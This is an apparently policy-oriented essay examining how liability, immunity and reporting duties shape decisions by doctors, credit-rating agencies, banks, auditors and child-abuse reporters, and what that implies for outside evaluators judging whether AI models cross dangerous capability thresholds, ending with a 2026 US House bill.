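It is uncertain whether ordering more tests protects doctors from malpractice claims. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* found that doctors who spent more on their hospital patients faced fewer claims later. Among the highest spenders, who averaged $39,379 per hospital stay, 0.3% faced a claim each year, compared with 1.5% of the lowest spenders, who averaged $19,725. The highest spenders may have had different patients or been better doctors. Still, a doctor who sees this pattern among colleagues would naturally conclude that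 doing more lowers the risk of a claim.

### When the procedure itself draws the suit

In childbirth, more liability may mean less treatment rather than more. A doctor who delays a caesarean can be sued if the baby is harmed, but the operation can leave the mother with an infection or unable to have more children. Doctors also earn roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, and it takes them less time. In a doubtful case, fear of a suit over the operation would deter a doctor who might otherwise operate for the fee.

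Currie and MacLeod studied a sample of American births between 1989 and 2001, in states that had changed their malpractice laws. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce liability, raised the rate of caesareans by about 5%. Preventable complications rose by about 6%, which suggests that doctors took less care. The rate of complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech position, did not change.

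A different reform, which restricted the "deep pockets" rule, reduced caesareans by about 7% and preventable complications by about 13%. The rule had let a patient collect all the damages from any one defendant. A similar change in 1995 reduced auditors' liability, because they were often the defendant with money left, but in malpractice cases that defendant is usually the hospital. Currie and MacLeod argue that after the reform, doctors bear more of the responsibility for their own mistakes and can shift less of it to the hospital, which would mean that their liability rose.

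That is an interpretation, because nobody can measure how much of the liability moved from hospitals to doctors. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the results. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings that reforms reduced caesareans and other intensive birth procedures, ten that reforms increased them and 30 that showed no effect. But Frakes and Gruber found in a later study that military doctors performed more caesareans on patients who could not sue, which fits Currie and MacLeod's theory. The study of physician spending is evidence against it, since obstetricians who performed more caesareans faced fewer claims. Liability still discourages whichever choice is more likely to end in a suit, even if caesareans turn out to be a poor example.

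An AI evaluator's declaration that a threshold has been crossed resembles a caesarean in that it is a visible act that leaves an identifiable party worse off. A law that simply made evaluators more liable for their findings could therefore reduce the number of declarations, if developers were the ones who sued under it.

### Avoidance

Liability also affects which doctors are available. Courtemanche and Garuccio found that damage caps often increase the number of doctors in a state. One study found growth only in specialties with a high risk of suits, and another found it only in rural areas, where doctors are scarce. Without caps, fear of suits presumably keeps some doctors away from the patients who most need them.

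Doctors seem to avoid likely plaintiffs more than difficult cases. In the survey from Türkiye, about a third of emergency doctors said they avoided patients who seemed likely to sue, and considerably fewer avoided patients with complex conditions. If evaluators did the same, careful ones would turn down work from a developer with a reputation for suing. The developer could then hire a friendlier evaluator, or one with too little money to lose much in a lawsuit.

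An evaluator can also avoid a subject. It might test a model's coding ability but leave biological weapons to somebody else, because an error there would be catastrophic and the tests are hard to interpret. If several evaluators did this, the most dangerous abilities would get the least outside testing. Published reports would not show the avoidance, because they cover only the work that evaluators accept. A study that counted declarations and clearances would also miss it, much as a study of patients' records misses the patients a surgeon refused to treat.

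An inconclusive report is a milder form of avoidance. The heart patients' records suggest that doctors under threat of suits keep testing until they have a definite answer. But doctors can usually order the next test without asking anyone, while an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission for more access and time. If the developer refuses, the evaluator has an honest excuse for reaching no conclusion and is safe from most suits by either side.

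### From doctors to AI evaluators

The military study gives a rough idea of how much fear of suits might affect an evaluator's decisions. Suppose evaluators without this fear would declare a crossing in 20 of every 100 assessments. If fear of developers' suits reduced declarations by the same proportion as immunity reduced diagnostic testing, they would declare about 16. The cut-off formula can predict a far bigger change, with an evaluator clearing almost everything. Real professionals also act for other reasons, such as pride in their work and concern for the people affected, and these keep most of their decisions the same. Four missing declarations per 100 assessments could still matter a great deal if one of them concerned a model that helped somebody start an epidemic.

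The effect on evaluators could easily be larger than that. Most medical decisions are clear enough that liability can't change them, but it is almost by definition unclear whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. Doctors' insurance also pays nearly all claims against them, so the 22% is mostly a response to stress, lost time and damaged reputations. A small evaluator without good insurance would have the same worries and could also go bankrupt.

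Fees complicate the comparison between doctors and AI evaluators. Frakes (2015) presents evidence that defensive medicine depends on whether doctors profit from providing excessive care. A doctor who is paid for each test has two reasons to order it, the fee and the fear of a lawsuit, so studies of such doctors may attribute some of the fee's effect to the fear of lawsuits. An evaluator that depends on a developer's payments also has two reasons to clear the model, the payments and the fear of liability for declaring that a threshold has been crossed. METR takes no money from AI companies, so the salaried military doctors are probably a better guide to its behaviour than doctors in private practice.

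Doctors also judge thousands of similar cases, so they learn roughly how often a headache turns out to be a tumour. They can defend a decision by showing that most colleagues would have made the same one. An AI evaluator may finish a handful of assessments in a year, each of a new model with new abilities, so it has few chances to discover that its fears were exaggerated. It also has no settled professional custom to cite in court.

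## Credit-rating agencies before and after the 2010 change in liability

Credit-rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more closely than auditors or doctors do. Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three largest, grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Each grade is an opinion about a future risk, and the borrower usually pays for it. A bad grade hurts the borrower at once because lenders demand more interest.

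Credit ratings run from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. BBB- is the lowest "investment grade", and anything below it is speculative, or "junk". Many funds avoid junk bonds, so the line between BBB- and BB+ works much like a capability threshold. A junk rating for a borrower that keeps paying is a false alarm, and an investment-grade rating for one that soon defaults is a missed warning.

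Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave very high grades to risky securities built from home loans. In *The New Rules of the Rating Game*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015) note that critics blamed the agencies for inflated and often outdated ratings. The agencies' dependence on fees is one likely reason. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) adds that so many financial rules referred to ratings that borrowers needed them even if they gave investors very little information. A law that required an approved evaluator's clearance before an AI model's release could have the same effect, because developers would pay for the clearance even if the tests were poor.

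### Borrowers who sued over a warning

In *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2007), a Michigan software company sued the agency it had paid to rate it. Compuware had asked Moody's in late 1999 to rate a $900m credit line, for fees of $225,000. Moody's first gave it the second-lowest investment grade, then in August 2002 cut the rating by two steps to the highest junk grade.

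When Moody's downgraded Compuware, the company had $270m in cash and had borrowed nothing on its credit line. But its revenue was falling, and it had just sued IBM, although more than 80% of its software revenue came from IBM-related products. Compuware responded by suing Moody's for defamation and breach of contract.

The defamation claim failed because Compuware could not show actual malice, which would have required evidence that Moody's knew its report was false or seriously doubted its truth. Moody's had asked Compuware about the IBM dispute and received a one-paragraph reply. It had also sent Compuware a draft and made the only factual correction the company requested, deleting one word from IBM's name. The judges added that the rating itself could not be defamatory because it was a prediction that depended on a subjective weighing of many factors, so nobody could prove it false.

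Compuware tried to avoid this problem with its contract claim. Under Michigan law, a contract includes an implied promise to do the work with reasonable skill, and Compuware argued that Moody's had broken that promise. Two of the three judges required proof of actual malice for this claim too. They reasoned that Moody's had promised only to publish an opinion and had done so, and that Compuware's real complaint was about its reputation. They suspected that Compuware would not have complained about an equally careless rating that was too favourable.

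Judge Rogers disagreed about the contract. Rogers argued that companies can agree to give up some of their freedom of speech, and that Moody's could have excluded the promise of reasonable skill from the contract if it did not want to keep that promise.

If other courts follow the majority, a developer will struggle to hold an evaluator liable for carelessly raising a false alarm, whether it sues for negligence or breach of contract. But the Sixth Circuit limited its ruling to contracts solely about publishing an opinion, and to promises that the law implies. AI evaluators' contracts usually cover access and confidentiality too, and a developer could add an express promise to follow a particular test procedure. The evaluator would then probably have to defend its procedure without the protection of the actual malice standard.

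An earlier case involved a borrower that had not hired Moody's. According to Education Week (1996), the schools of Jefferson County, Colorado, were refinancing $110m of debt in 1993 when Moody's published a negative report that they had not requested. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (1999), buyers had ordered nearly all the bonds when, less than two hours into the sale, Moody's announced that the outlook for the district's debt was "negative". Orders stopped, some buyers cancelled, and the district said it lost $769,000 because it had to offer a higher interest rate. It alleged that Moody's was punishing it for hiring two other agencies.

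The court upheld the dismissal of the suit without deciding whether the allegation of revenge was true. It held that "negative outlook" was too vague to prove false, and that an opinion is protected even if the motive for it is spiteful. If the allegation was true, the case shows a danger of protecting warnings so strongly, because an agency could use them to frighten borrowers into hiring it.

The judges warned that calling a statement an opinion is not a complete defence, and that the same vague phrases might lose their protection if Moody's had combined them with specific false statements of fact. They contrasted the case with one in which a broadcaster had said that a product "didn't work", a claim that a court could check. A declaration that an AI model has crossed a threshold probably falls between the two. It might say that the model "may be able to help an attacker", which would be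 hard to disprove, or that it "completed nine of the ten tasks", which is a statement of fact. An evaluator that feared a suit might therefore leave out accurate details that would make its warning more convincing.

Such suits appear to be rare. Moody's had downgraded a great many borrowers by the time Compuware sued. Yet a Moody's spokeswoman said the company had faced only one earlier suit of this kind, the Colorado case, according to Tech Monitor's *Moody’s dismisses Compuware conflict of interest claim*.

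### Suits over missed warnings

Before 2010, investors who lost money on highly rated securities also found it hard to win lawsuits against the agencies. The agencies argued that their ratings were free speech, so investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was wrong or recklessly ignored signs that it was. Law Journal Newsletters' *Civil Liability of Rating Agencies* (2010) describes a few fraud suits that survived early dismissal because the investors could point to such facts.

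A federal judge in New York also ruled that ratings might not count as protected speech if the agency does not distribute them to the public, as Time reported. An AI evaluator's confidential report to a developer's board might likewise get less protection than a published one.

The US Justice Department and several states also sued S&P, accusing it of fraud over its ratings of mortgage securities. Dodd Frank Update names WesCorp, a financial institution that collapsed after huge losses on securities S&P had rated, as one of the victims. S&P paid $1.375bn in 2015 to settle these cases. Public authorities can thus sue when the victims are too scattered to do so, which weakens the premise that a missed threshold crossing rarely leads to a lawsuit.

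In July 2010, Congress increased the agencies' exposure to liability through the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis. In the Act, Congress described the agencies' work as "fundamentally commercial in character" and said they should face the same standards of liability as auditors. Investors could now bring a fraud case by alleging that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly, even if they could not show what the agency believed about the rating. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, could also suspend an agency's registration for a whole class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

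In practice, these penalties apply to only one of the two errors. Investors may sue an agency for giving a good grade to a company that later defaults, but hardly anyone would sue or fine an agency for giving a junk rating to a company that survives. In the cut-off model, the Act raised c_m and left c_f unchanged, which should have led the agencies to issue more warnings.

### More warnings after the Act

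Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, tested this prediction on 26,625 ratings of American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012, excluding financial companies. They compared ratings from before and after the Act became law, adjusting for differences in the companies' profits, debts, size and share-price swings.

For otherwise similar companies, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, which the study defined as a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. For an average bond, the chance of a false warning rose by about 14 percentage points.

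Without the adjustments, false warnings fell from 44.8% of ratings to 39.2%. The economy was recovering and companies' finances were improving, so one would expect better ratings and fewer warnings of any kind. The result therefore depends on how well the adjustments account for these improvements.

The study also counts a junk rating as a false warning if the bond doesn't default within a year, but a junk rating means that a borrower is riskier than most, not that it will probably default that soon. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and counted only the lower junk grades. However, no bond in their sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, so by this measure there were no missed warnings for the Act to reduce. The study could therefore detect the harm from extra caution but not its main benefit.

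Investors seem to have taken downgrades less seriously after the Act. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and by 0.65% after it. Share prices fell by an average of 2.46% before and 1.25% after, although this difference was less certain statistically. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. If AI evaluators started declaring crossings mainly to protect themselves, regulators would likewise learn less from each declaration.

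Dimitrov and colleagues attribute these results to the agencies' concern for their reputations. They draw on a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser who fears looking biased gives the advice that looks unbiased, regardless of the evidence. After the crisis, an agency that gave a high rating risked looking as though it had sold it, and the Act made that suspicion more damaging.

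A test of this idea compared industries, because Moody's and S&P have more future income to protect where their rival Fitch is weak. In the industries where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a false warning after the Act were 8.2 times what they had been before it. In other industries, they were 1.35 times the earlier odds.

It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. The crisis had already damaged the agencies' reputations, and the Act applied to all of them at once, which left no unaffected agency for comparison. Ratings had also become harsher after the 2001 recession, even though Congress had not increased the agencies' liability then. However, that earlier change was no stronger where Fitch was weak, and the later one grew stronger as the bill neared passage. Liability probably contributed, but the 1.84 figure shouldn't be attributed to it alone.

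The weaker reaction to downgrades may have another cause. In October 2010, Dodd-Frank ended an exemption that had let companies give rating agencies confidential information they could not share selectively with other outsiders. The agencies argued that losing the exemption was unlikely to change much in practice, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017). But *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* finds that share prices stopped reacting significantly to rating changes after the exemption ended, although bond prices still reacted. An AI evaluator that lost access to a developer's records might also give less informative warnings, however much it feared missing a crossed threshold.

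Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024) dispute the view that the Act failed to improve ratings. They found that ratings followed companies' financial figures more closely after Dodd-Frank and predicted defaults better, at least partly for that reason. Both studies could be right. If an agency marked every company down by one step, it would give more false warnings, but its ranking of the companies would predict defaults as well as before. Better use of the financial figures could then improve that ranking.

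Relying on figures also gives an agency evidence to defend its ratings in court. Figures may work well for corporate debt, because long records of accounts and defaults show which ones matter. AI evaluators have no such records, and a benchmark score can badly understate a model's abilities, as GPT-4 Turbo's first score did.

### The agencies refuse

The agencies avoided another part of the Act entirely. A company that sells securities to the American public must file a registration statement describing them, and the accountants, engineers and other experts whose work the statement uses are liable for errors in their part of it. The expert has to prove that it took due care, rather than investors having to prove that it was careless. The SEC had exempted the main rating agencies from this rule since 1982, and Dodd-Frank ended the exemption on July 22, 2010.

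Experts take on this liability only if they agree in writing to let the company use their work in the document. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, all refused to consent. Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, said on behalf of the SEC's staff that this should not meaningfully affect ordinary corporate bonds, which came under different rules. But for securities backed by car loans, mortgages and other debts, the SEC required the document to state the rating whenever a sale depended on one, so sellers could not comply without the agencies' consent.

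All public offerings of asset-backed securities stopped on July 22, 2010, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011). Ford's lending arm had to postpone a $1.08bn sale, as Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes.

The same day, SEC staff said that for six months they would not recommend action against sellers who left out the ratings, and Ford went ahead with its sale. In November, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended this relief "pending further notice" because the agencies still refused to consent. More than 11 years later, Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and its allies were still asking the SEC to reverse the decision. Partnoy concludes that the SEC "gutted" the new liability.

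The Massachusetts attorney general, Martha Coakley, thought the SEC should have let the agencies charge more for the extra risk, or recognised new agencies willing to accept it. Legal consultants to Moody's had warned of "crushing liability". Coakley replied that people had made similar predictions about this kind of liability before, and that investors then went 30 years without winning a substantial sum under it.

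The market closed for only a day, so nobody knows whether the agencies would eventually have accepted the liability for a higher fee. They lost very little by refusing, because they could still rate the securities and collect fees, and investors could still find the ratings outside the official document.

AI evaluators might also withdraw if lawmakers sharply increased their liability for missed crossings. An evaluator's cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs, but larger costs make it less willing to take a job. In the original example, where a false alarm costs the evaluator $2m, lawmakers could lower its cut-off to the public's 0.10 by raising the cost of a missed crossing from $0.1m to $18m. If the evaluator then cleared a model with a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, its expected loss would be $0.9m. Unless the job was worth more than that to the evaluator, it would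 do better to refuse.

The cut-off would be the same if the cost of a false alarm fell to about $11,000 and the cost of a missed crossing stayed at $100,000. The expected loss from clearing the same model would then be only $5,000.

If evaluators withdrew, the consequences would depend on whether the law required an outside evaluation. If it did, developers could not release new models, and the regulator would come under the same pressure as the SEC did. Otherwise, developers could release them without any outside test. The evaluators with the most to lose would probably leave first, while those too poor to pay damages for a catastrophe could stay.

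## Immunity for those who report: banks, auditors and child-abuse reporters

Barring suits over warnings is another way to lower an evaluator's cut-off, and American law already bars such suits against several groups. Customers cannot sue a bank for reporting them as suspicious, companies cannot sue an auditor for telling the government about their uncorrected illegal acts, and parents generally cannot sue a teacher who reports suspected child abuse in good faith. Banks, auditors and teachers also face penalties if they stay silent. Lawmakers could give AI evaluators immunity without penalties for silence, so it would help to know whether the immunity or the penalties make people report.

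### Banks

An American bank must file a suspicious-activity report when a customer's transactions look like money laundering or another crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury that shares reports with police and other agencies. Under *Title 31* of the U.S. Code, a bank that reports a possible violation "shall not be liable to any person" for the report under any federal or state law, or under any contract. The protection also covers the bank's employees and voluntary reports.

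The words about contracts would matter most to an AI evaluator, because they would bar a developer's claim for breach of confidentiality over a report to a government agency. They would not protect an evaluator that published its warning.

The law doesn't mention good faith, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether to require it. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the court for Florida and its neighbours protected only banks that had suspected a crime in good faith. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the court for New York refused to add that condition, partly because Congress had dropped it from an earlier draft. A good-faith condition lets the customer dispute the bank's good faith, so the bank may have to pay lawyers for longer before it wins.

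Banks must also keep their reports secret from the customer. A customer who never learns of a report can't sue over it or move to another bank in protest, so secrecy lowers both c_f (the cost of a false alarm) and k (the extra cost of any warning). An AI developer, by contrast, would almost certainly know which evaluator had declared that its model crossed a threshold.

A bank that fails to report can face large government penalties, because the immunity covers only private suits. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency imposed more than $1.3bn in civil penalties that year. Nearly all of it came from TD Bank, which had failed to monitor huge numbers of transactions.

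Banks and other financial firms face almost no penalty for a false alarm but a large one for a missed crime, so the cut-off model predicts that they will file many reports. They filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

### How many of the reports anyone uses

Police find some of the reports valuable. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, searched the financial reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, and about 10% of the investigations they opened began with a suspicious-activity report. In a survey of about 1,400 people who search the database, 91% called the information valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

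These figures give the share of investigations that involve a report, but the share of reports that help an investigation could be tiny even if every investigator relied on reports. The FBI's figures allow a very rough estimate of that second share. People under investigation in five of its main programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of the total. The real share must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies use the database and an old report can become useful years later.

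In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, asked 19 of them how often law enforcement had contacted them about a report. The median was about 4% of reports. This figure is probably too low as well, because banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful and investigators can use a report without calling the bank. Congress evidently wanted a better figure, since a January 2021 law in the U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* (2020) requires the attorney general to report every year on how often the banks' information leads to action.

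### Crying wolf

If most reports are useless, the useful ones may also be harder to find. Takáts (2011) built the first formal model of this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*.

In the model, a bank monitors a transfer, sees a suspicious or reassuring signal that is sometimes wrong, and decides whether to report the transfer. Investigators see only whether the bank reported, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. They then choose how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine if they uncover laundering it did not report, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

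Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. It will flag 90 of the 100 laundering transfers and 990 of the 9,900 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these 1,080 transfers, one report in 12 concerns real laundering, and investigators with time to check 1,000 reports will find about 83 cases. If the bank reports all 10,000 transfers, the same investigators will find about ten.

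Which of these happens depends on the fine. Say that a report costs the bank $50 and that investigators uncover a tenth of the laundering that nobody reports. A suspicious transfer has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, so silence carries a 0.83% chance of a fine, and any fine above $6,000 makes reporting worthwhile. A reassuring transfer has only a 0.11% chance of being laundering. The bank will report it only if the fine exceeds about $446,000. Fines between these two figures produce useful reports, and higher ones lead the bank to report everything. (The numbers are invented, and the full model also lets investigators adjust their effort to the reports they receive.)

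An early draft, Takáts (2006), proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks take account of the work that each extra report creates for investigators. The draft also concludes that fines should be lower when the crime is more harmful. The government already investigates harmful crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to be caught, and a larger fine could push the bank into reporting everything. This conclusion may not apply to AI, because a regulator often can't discover a missed threshold crossing by investigating harder on its own.

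Banks' behavior is suggestive evidence for the model. Takáts points out that American fines rose in the decade before 2006, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and that banks filed more and more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Estimates of the amount of laundering stayed about the same. Regulators had also begun to complain of "defensive filing", and one bank had wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and new rules also extended the duty to report to more kinds of business.

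*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that fear of penalties led firms in most of the European countries studied to report more, while the quality of the information declined. In the Netherlands, however, the number of reports fell and their quality improved.

A more careful study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), used confidential Italian data on inspections and on the quality of each bank's reports. It compared how reporting changed at inspected banks with how it changed at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, notably when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. A bank that expects an inspection may look harder at its customers as well as lower its cut-off for reporting. A fine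 for failing to report is a cruder kind of pressure, so the Italian result doesn't refute Takáts, but it shows that more pressure doesn't necessarily make reports worse.

AI evaluators are unlikely to send a regulator more reports than it can read, because together they finish perhaps a few dozen assessments a year. They can also explain how confident they are, which a bank in Takáts's model cannot do. But a law or policy might attach the same consequences to every declaration. If evaluators then declared a crossing for nearly every new model, officials would learn as little from a declaration as from a bank's report on a transfer that looked legitimate.

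### Auditors who find a crime

The 1995 Act that made it harder for investors to sue auditors also gave auditors a new duty. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15*) applies when an auditor comes across signs that a listed company has broken the law. The resulting report goes to the SEC in confidence, unlike a going-concern opinion.

The auditor must take several steps before it reports anything to the government. It first decides whether an illegal act is likely and, if so, makes sure that the company's audit committee or board knows. If it then concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that the company has not fixed the problem in time, and that this failure will probably force it to resign or change its audit report, it tells the board, which has one business day to notify the SEC. The auditor has to report to the SEC itself only if the board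 doesn't send it a copy of that notice. It must then do so within one more business day, even if it resigns.

No auditor "shall be liable in a private action for any finding, conclusion, or statement" in that report. As with banks, the text has no good-faith requirement. But the protection is much narrower than the banks', since it covers the report to the SEC and doesn't mention the earlier warnings to managers. Investors can also still sue over any clean audits the same firm signed in previous years, and a report of a crime would give them a good reason to look at those.

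The penalty for failing to report is also weaker. The SEC can impose a civil penalty under Section 10A only if the auditor broke the rule wilfully, so an auditor that carelessly missed the crime does not face this penalty, though it may face others.

Auditors have hardly ever used the procedure. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted 29 reports to the SEC up to mid-May 2003, six of them made by mid-December 1999 (*Securities Exchange Act*, 2003). The total includes notices from boards as well as reports from auditors.

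Later figures are vaguer. In 2011, the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission "Rule 10A-1"* put the average at about five reports a year over the 15 years the rule had existed. The SEC repeated the sentence in 2014, still with "15 years", so the average looks like a rough estimate that nobody had updated. Several thousand companies have these audits each year, so five reports is about one for every thousand companies, or fewer.

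The reports that do arrive are unusually valuable. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated all of them. Of the 29 companies reported, the SEC had taken action against eight by May 2003 and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or corrected the problem to the SEC's satisfaction. At least 28% of the reports therefore led to action, a far higher share than any plausible figure for banks. The cut-off model would predict this for people who report only when they are nearly certain.

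### Why auditors report so little

The AICPA, the main American accounting body, told GAO that auditors file few reports because managers or directors usually fix the problem once the auditor raises it. The duty to report may help bring this about. The SEC argues that it gives auditors extra leverage over a reluctant client, since a threat to go to the regulator within days is hard to ignore. A rule that works mainly as a threat would produce few reports even if it worked well.

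SEC officials accepted that this was one reason but thought there were others. According to GAO's earlier *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), they also mentioned auditors who decide that the rule doesn't require a report. The AICPA disagreed.

The SEC's caseload supports its officials' view. In fiscal year 2002, the agency handled about 600 enforcement cases, of which about 23%, or roughly 140, involved accounting or auditing. Around that time it received about seven Section 10A reports a year. The auditor had probably never noticed the problem in many of the 140 cases, but it seems unlikely that companies had promptly fixed nearly all of the rest.

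By May 2003 the SEC had also brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received. Six had settled, and in five of those, auditors agreed to suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC.

The many steps give an auditor several places to stop. It can accept a weak promise from managers as timely action, or decide that the effect on the accounts isn't material. It may also be able to leave the engagement before reaching a firm conclusion. The SEC watches for such departures by reading companies' notices about changes of auditor. It received about 2,800 of these notices in fiscal 2002.

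Immunity also does nothing about the auditor's largest likely loss, which is the client's future fees.

### People who report child abuse

Doctors, teachers, social workers and many other professionals must report suspected child abuse to the authorities. The details vary by state, but the federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act makes certain grants available only to states that give people who report in good faith immunity from civil and criminal liability. Good faith normally means an honest suspicion, so the immunity covers a teacher who turns out to be wrong but not a parent who invents an accusation during a divorce.

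California goes further by protecting professionals with a duty to report even if they acted in bad faith. It requires good faith only from people who report voluntarily. The state can also repay up to $50,000 of a reporter's legal costs if a suit against them fails. Immunity alone doesn't cover the cost of a successful defense, which came to millions of dollars for Consumers Union.

A professional who knowingly fails to report suspected child abuse commits a crime in nearly every state, usually a misdemeanour. In California the maximum penalty is normally six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Prosecutions are rare. An injured child may also be able to sue, as California's highest court decided in *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a case about a doctor who had not recognised a battered child.

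State agencies received about 4.4 million referrals in fiscal 2023, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services, and judged that about half did not call for a response. Some 3.1 million children were the subject of an investigation or a milder alternative, and the agencies found that about 546,000 of them, or 18%, were victims of abuse or neglect. The other 82% include some real victims, because investigators often cannot prove abuse that happened and the milder alternative usually ends without any finding. But a great many innocent families were also investigated.

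Yet people with this duty often stay silent. In a study published in 2008, Emalee Flaherty and colleagues asked American doctors and nurses about injured children they had treated. The clinicians had not reported 27% of the injuries they thought were likely or very likely to be the result of abuse. The law plainly required them to report these cases, and they did not, despite immunity for reporting and the threat of jail for failing to. Many said they knew the family or doubted that a report would help the child.

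### When states widened the duty

Some American states require every adult to report suspected abuse, while others require it only of certain professions. Grace Ho, Deborah Gross and Amie Bettencourt compared the two groups in 2017, using a year of national data on physical abuse. States with a universal duty had no higher rates of reports or of confirmed reports, and each report was less likely to be confirmed. The states differ in other ways, so this doesn't show what would happen if a state changed its law. Neighbours and relatives who report have immunity in both groups of states, but they are required to report in only one. Since reporting rates were no higher there, the results suggest that ordinary people either don't know about the duty or don't expect anyone to enforce it.

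Pennsylvania changed its child-abuse reporting law after the assistant football coach Jerry Sandusky was convicted of abusing boys. From the end of 2014, it required more people to report suspected abuse and raised the penalties for failing to do so. Reports rose by more than a third in the following year, and confirmed cases rose by a smaller percentage. The state also widened its definition of abuse, which would have increased both figures even if nobody had become more willing to report.

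The clearest evidence comes from Western Australia, which in 2009 began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police to report child sexual abuse. The state already protected people who gave information in good faith, so the reform mostly added a duty to report and a fine for failing to. Ben Mathews and colleagues found that reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and confirmed cases rose from 160 to 327.

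The number of abused children whom the authorities identified doubled, although the share of reports that investigators confirmed fell from 24% to 13%. Roughly 1,790 extra reports a year uncovered 167 extra cases, or about one case for every 11 reports. Whether the extra reporting was worthwhile depends on how harmful a needless investigation is compared with a missed case, and the public's cut-off in the AI example depends on the same kind of comparison. When the law took effect, the state also trained professionals to recognise abuse, which may explain some of the increase in identified cases.

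### Immunity alone and immunity with a duty

Immunity might do very little by itself. Even with immunity, an evaluator that expects any declaration to cost it $0.1m in lost work (k) will never declare if a missed crossing costs it $0.1m or less. If a penalty raises the expected cost of a missed crossing to $1m, the cut-off probability for declaring falls from 1 to 0.10. But if the evaluator feared only lawsuits, immunity would reduce k to zero and no penalty would be needed.

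Banks and auditors fit this account fairly well. Both have strong immunity with no express requirement of good faith, yet banks file millions of reports and auditors file about five. Banks face large fines for failing to report and lose little by reporting, while auditors are penalised only if they wilfully fail to report, and they may lose a valuable client if they do report. Immunity alone does not guarantee that people will report.

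We can't tell from that comparison how much of the gap is due to the penalty. Banks handle billions of transactions and must report suspicions, whereas auditors must report only a serious illegal act that the company has refused to correct. Banks also keep their reports secret from the customer, who is one among thousands. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, and three cases are far too few to separate their effects. The child-abuse figures make the penalty look less important, since professionals file huge numbers of reports even though prosecutors rarely charge anyone for failing to report. Most of these professionals earn nothing from the family, and many care about the child.

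Changes within a single system are better evidence, because the immunity stayed the same while the pressure to report grew. Italian banks reported more after inspections, and Australian professionals reported more after they were required to. Section 10A reports rose from fewer than two a year before 2000 to about seven a year afterwards, and the SEC brought its first cases against auditors who failed to report in October 2000. Enron and the other accounting scandals of those years may explain much of that increase. Together, these cases make it likely that an enforced duty to report produces more reports than immunity alone.

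None of them measures the effect of immunity. Measuring it would take a law that introduced protection from suits without changing the duty to report or the penalty for failing to. In all three fields, the main protections arrived alongside duties or have long coexisted with them. Perhaps banks would report almost as much without immunity, because they fear a $1bn fine more than a customer's lawsuit. Immunity could matter much more to a small AI evaluator facing a rich developer.

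The effect of a reporting duty depends on what triggers it as well as on the penalty. A proposal to make AI evaluators refer dangerous findings to the government within 72 hours could cover any reasonable suspicion, as the rules for banks and teachers do, or only settled conclusions, as the rules for auditors do. Requiring reports on suspicion would catch more real threshold crossings but produce more false alarms, while requiring them only after a conclusion would let evaluators avoid reporting by calling their results inconclusive.

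## The American AI bills of 2026 and the evaluator's two errors

The 72-hour referral duty comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House sent it to two committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. It had not become law by early December and will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless enacted first.

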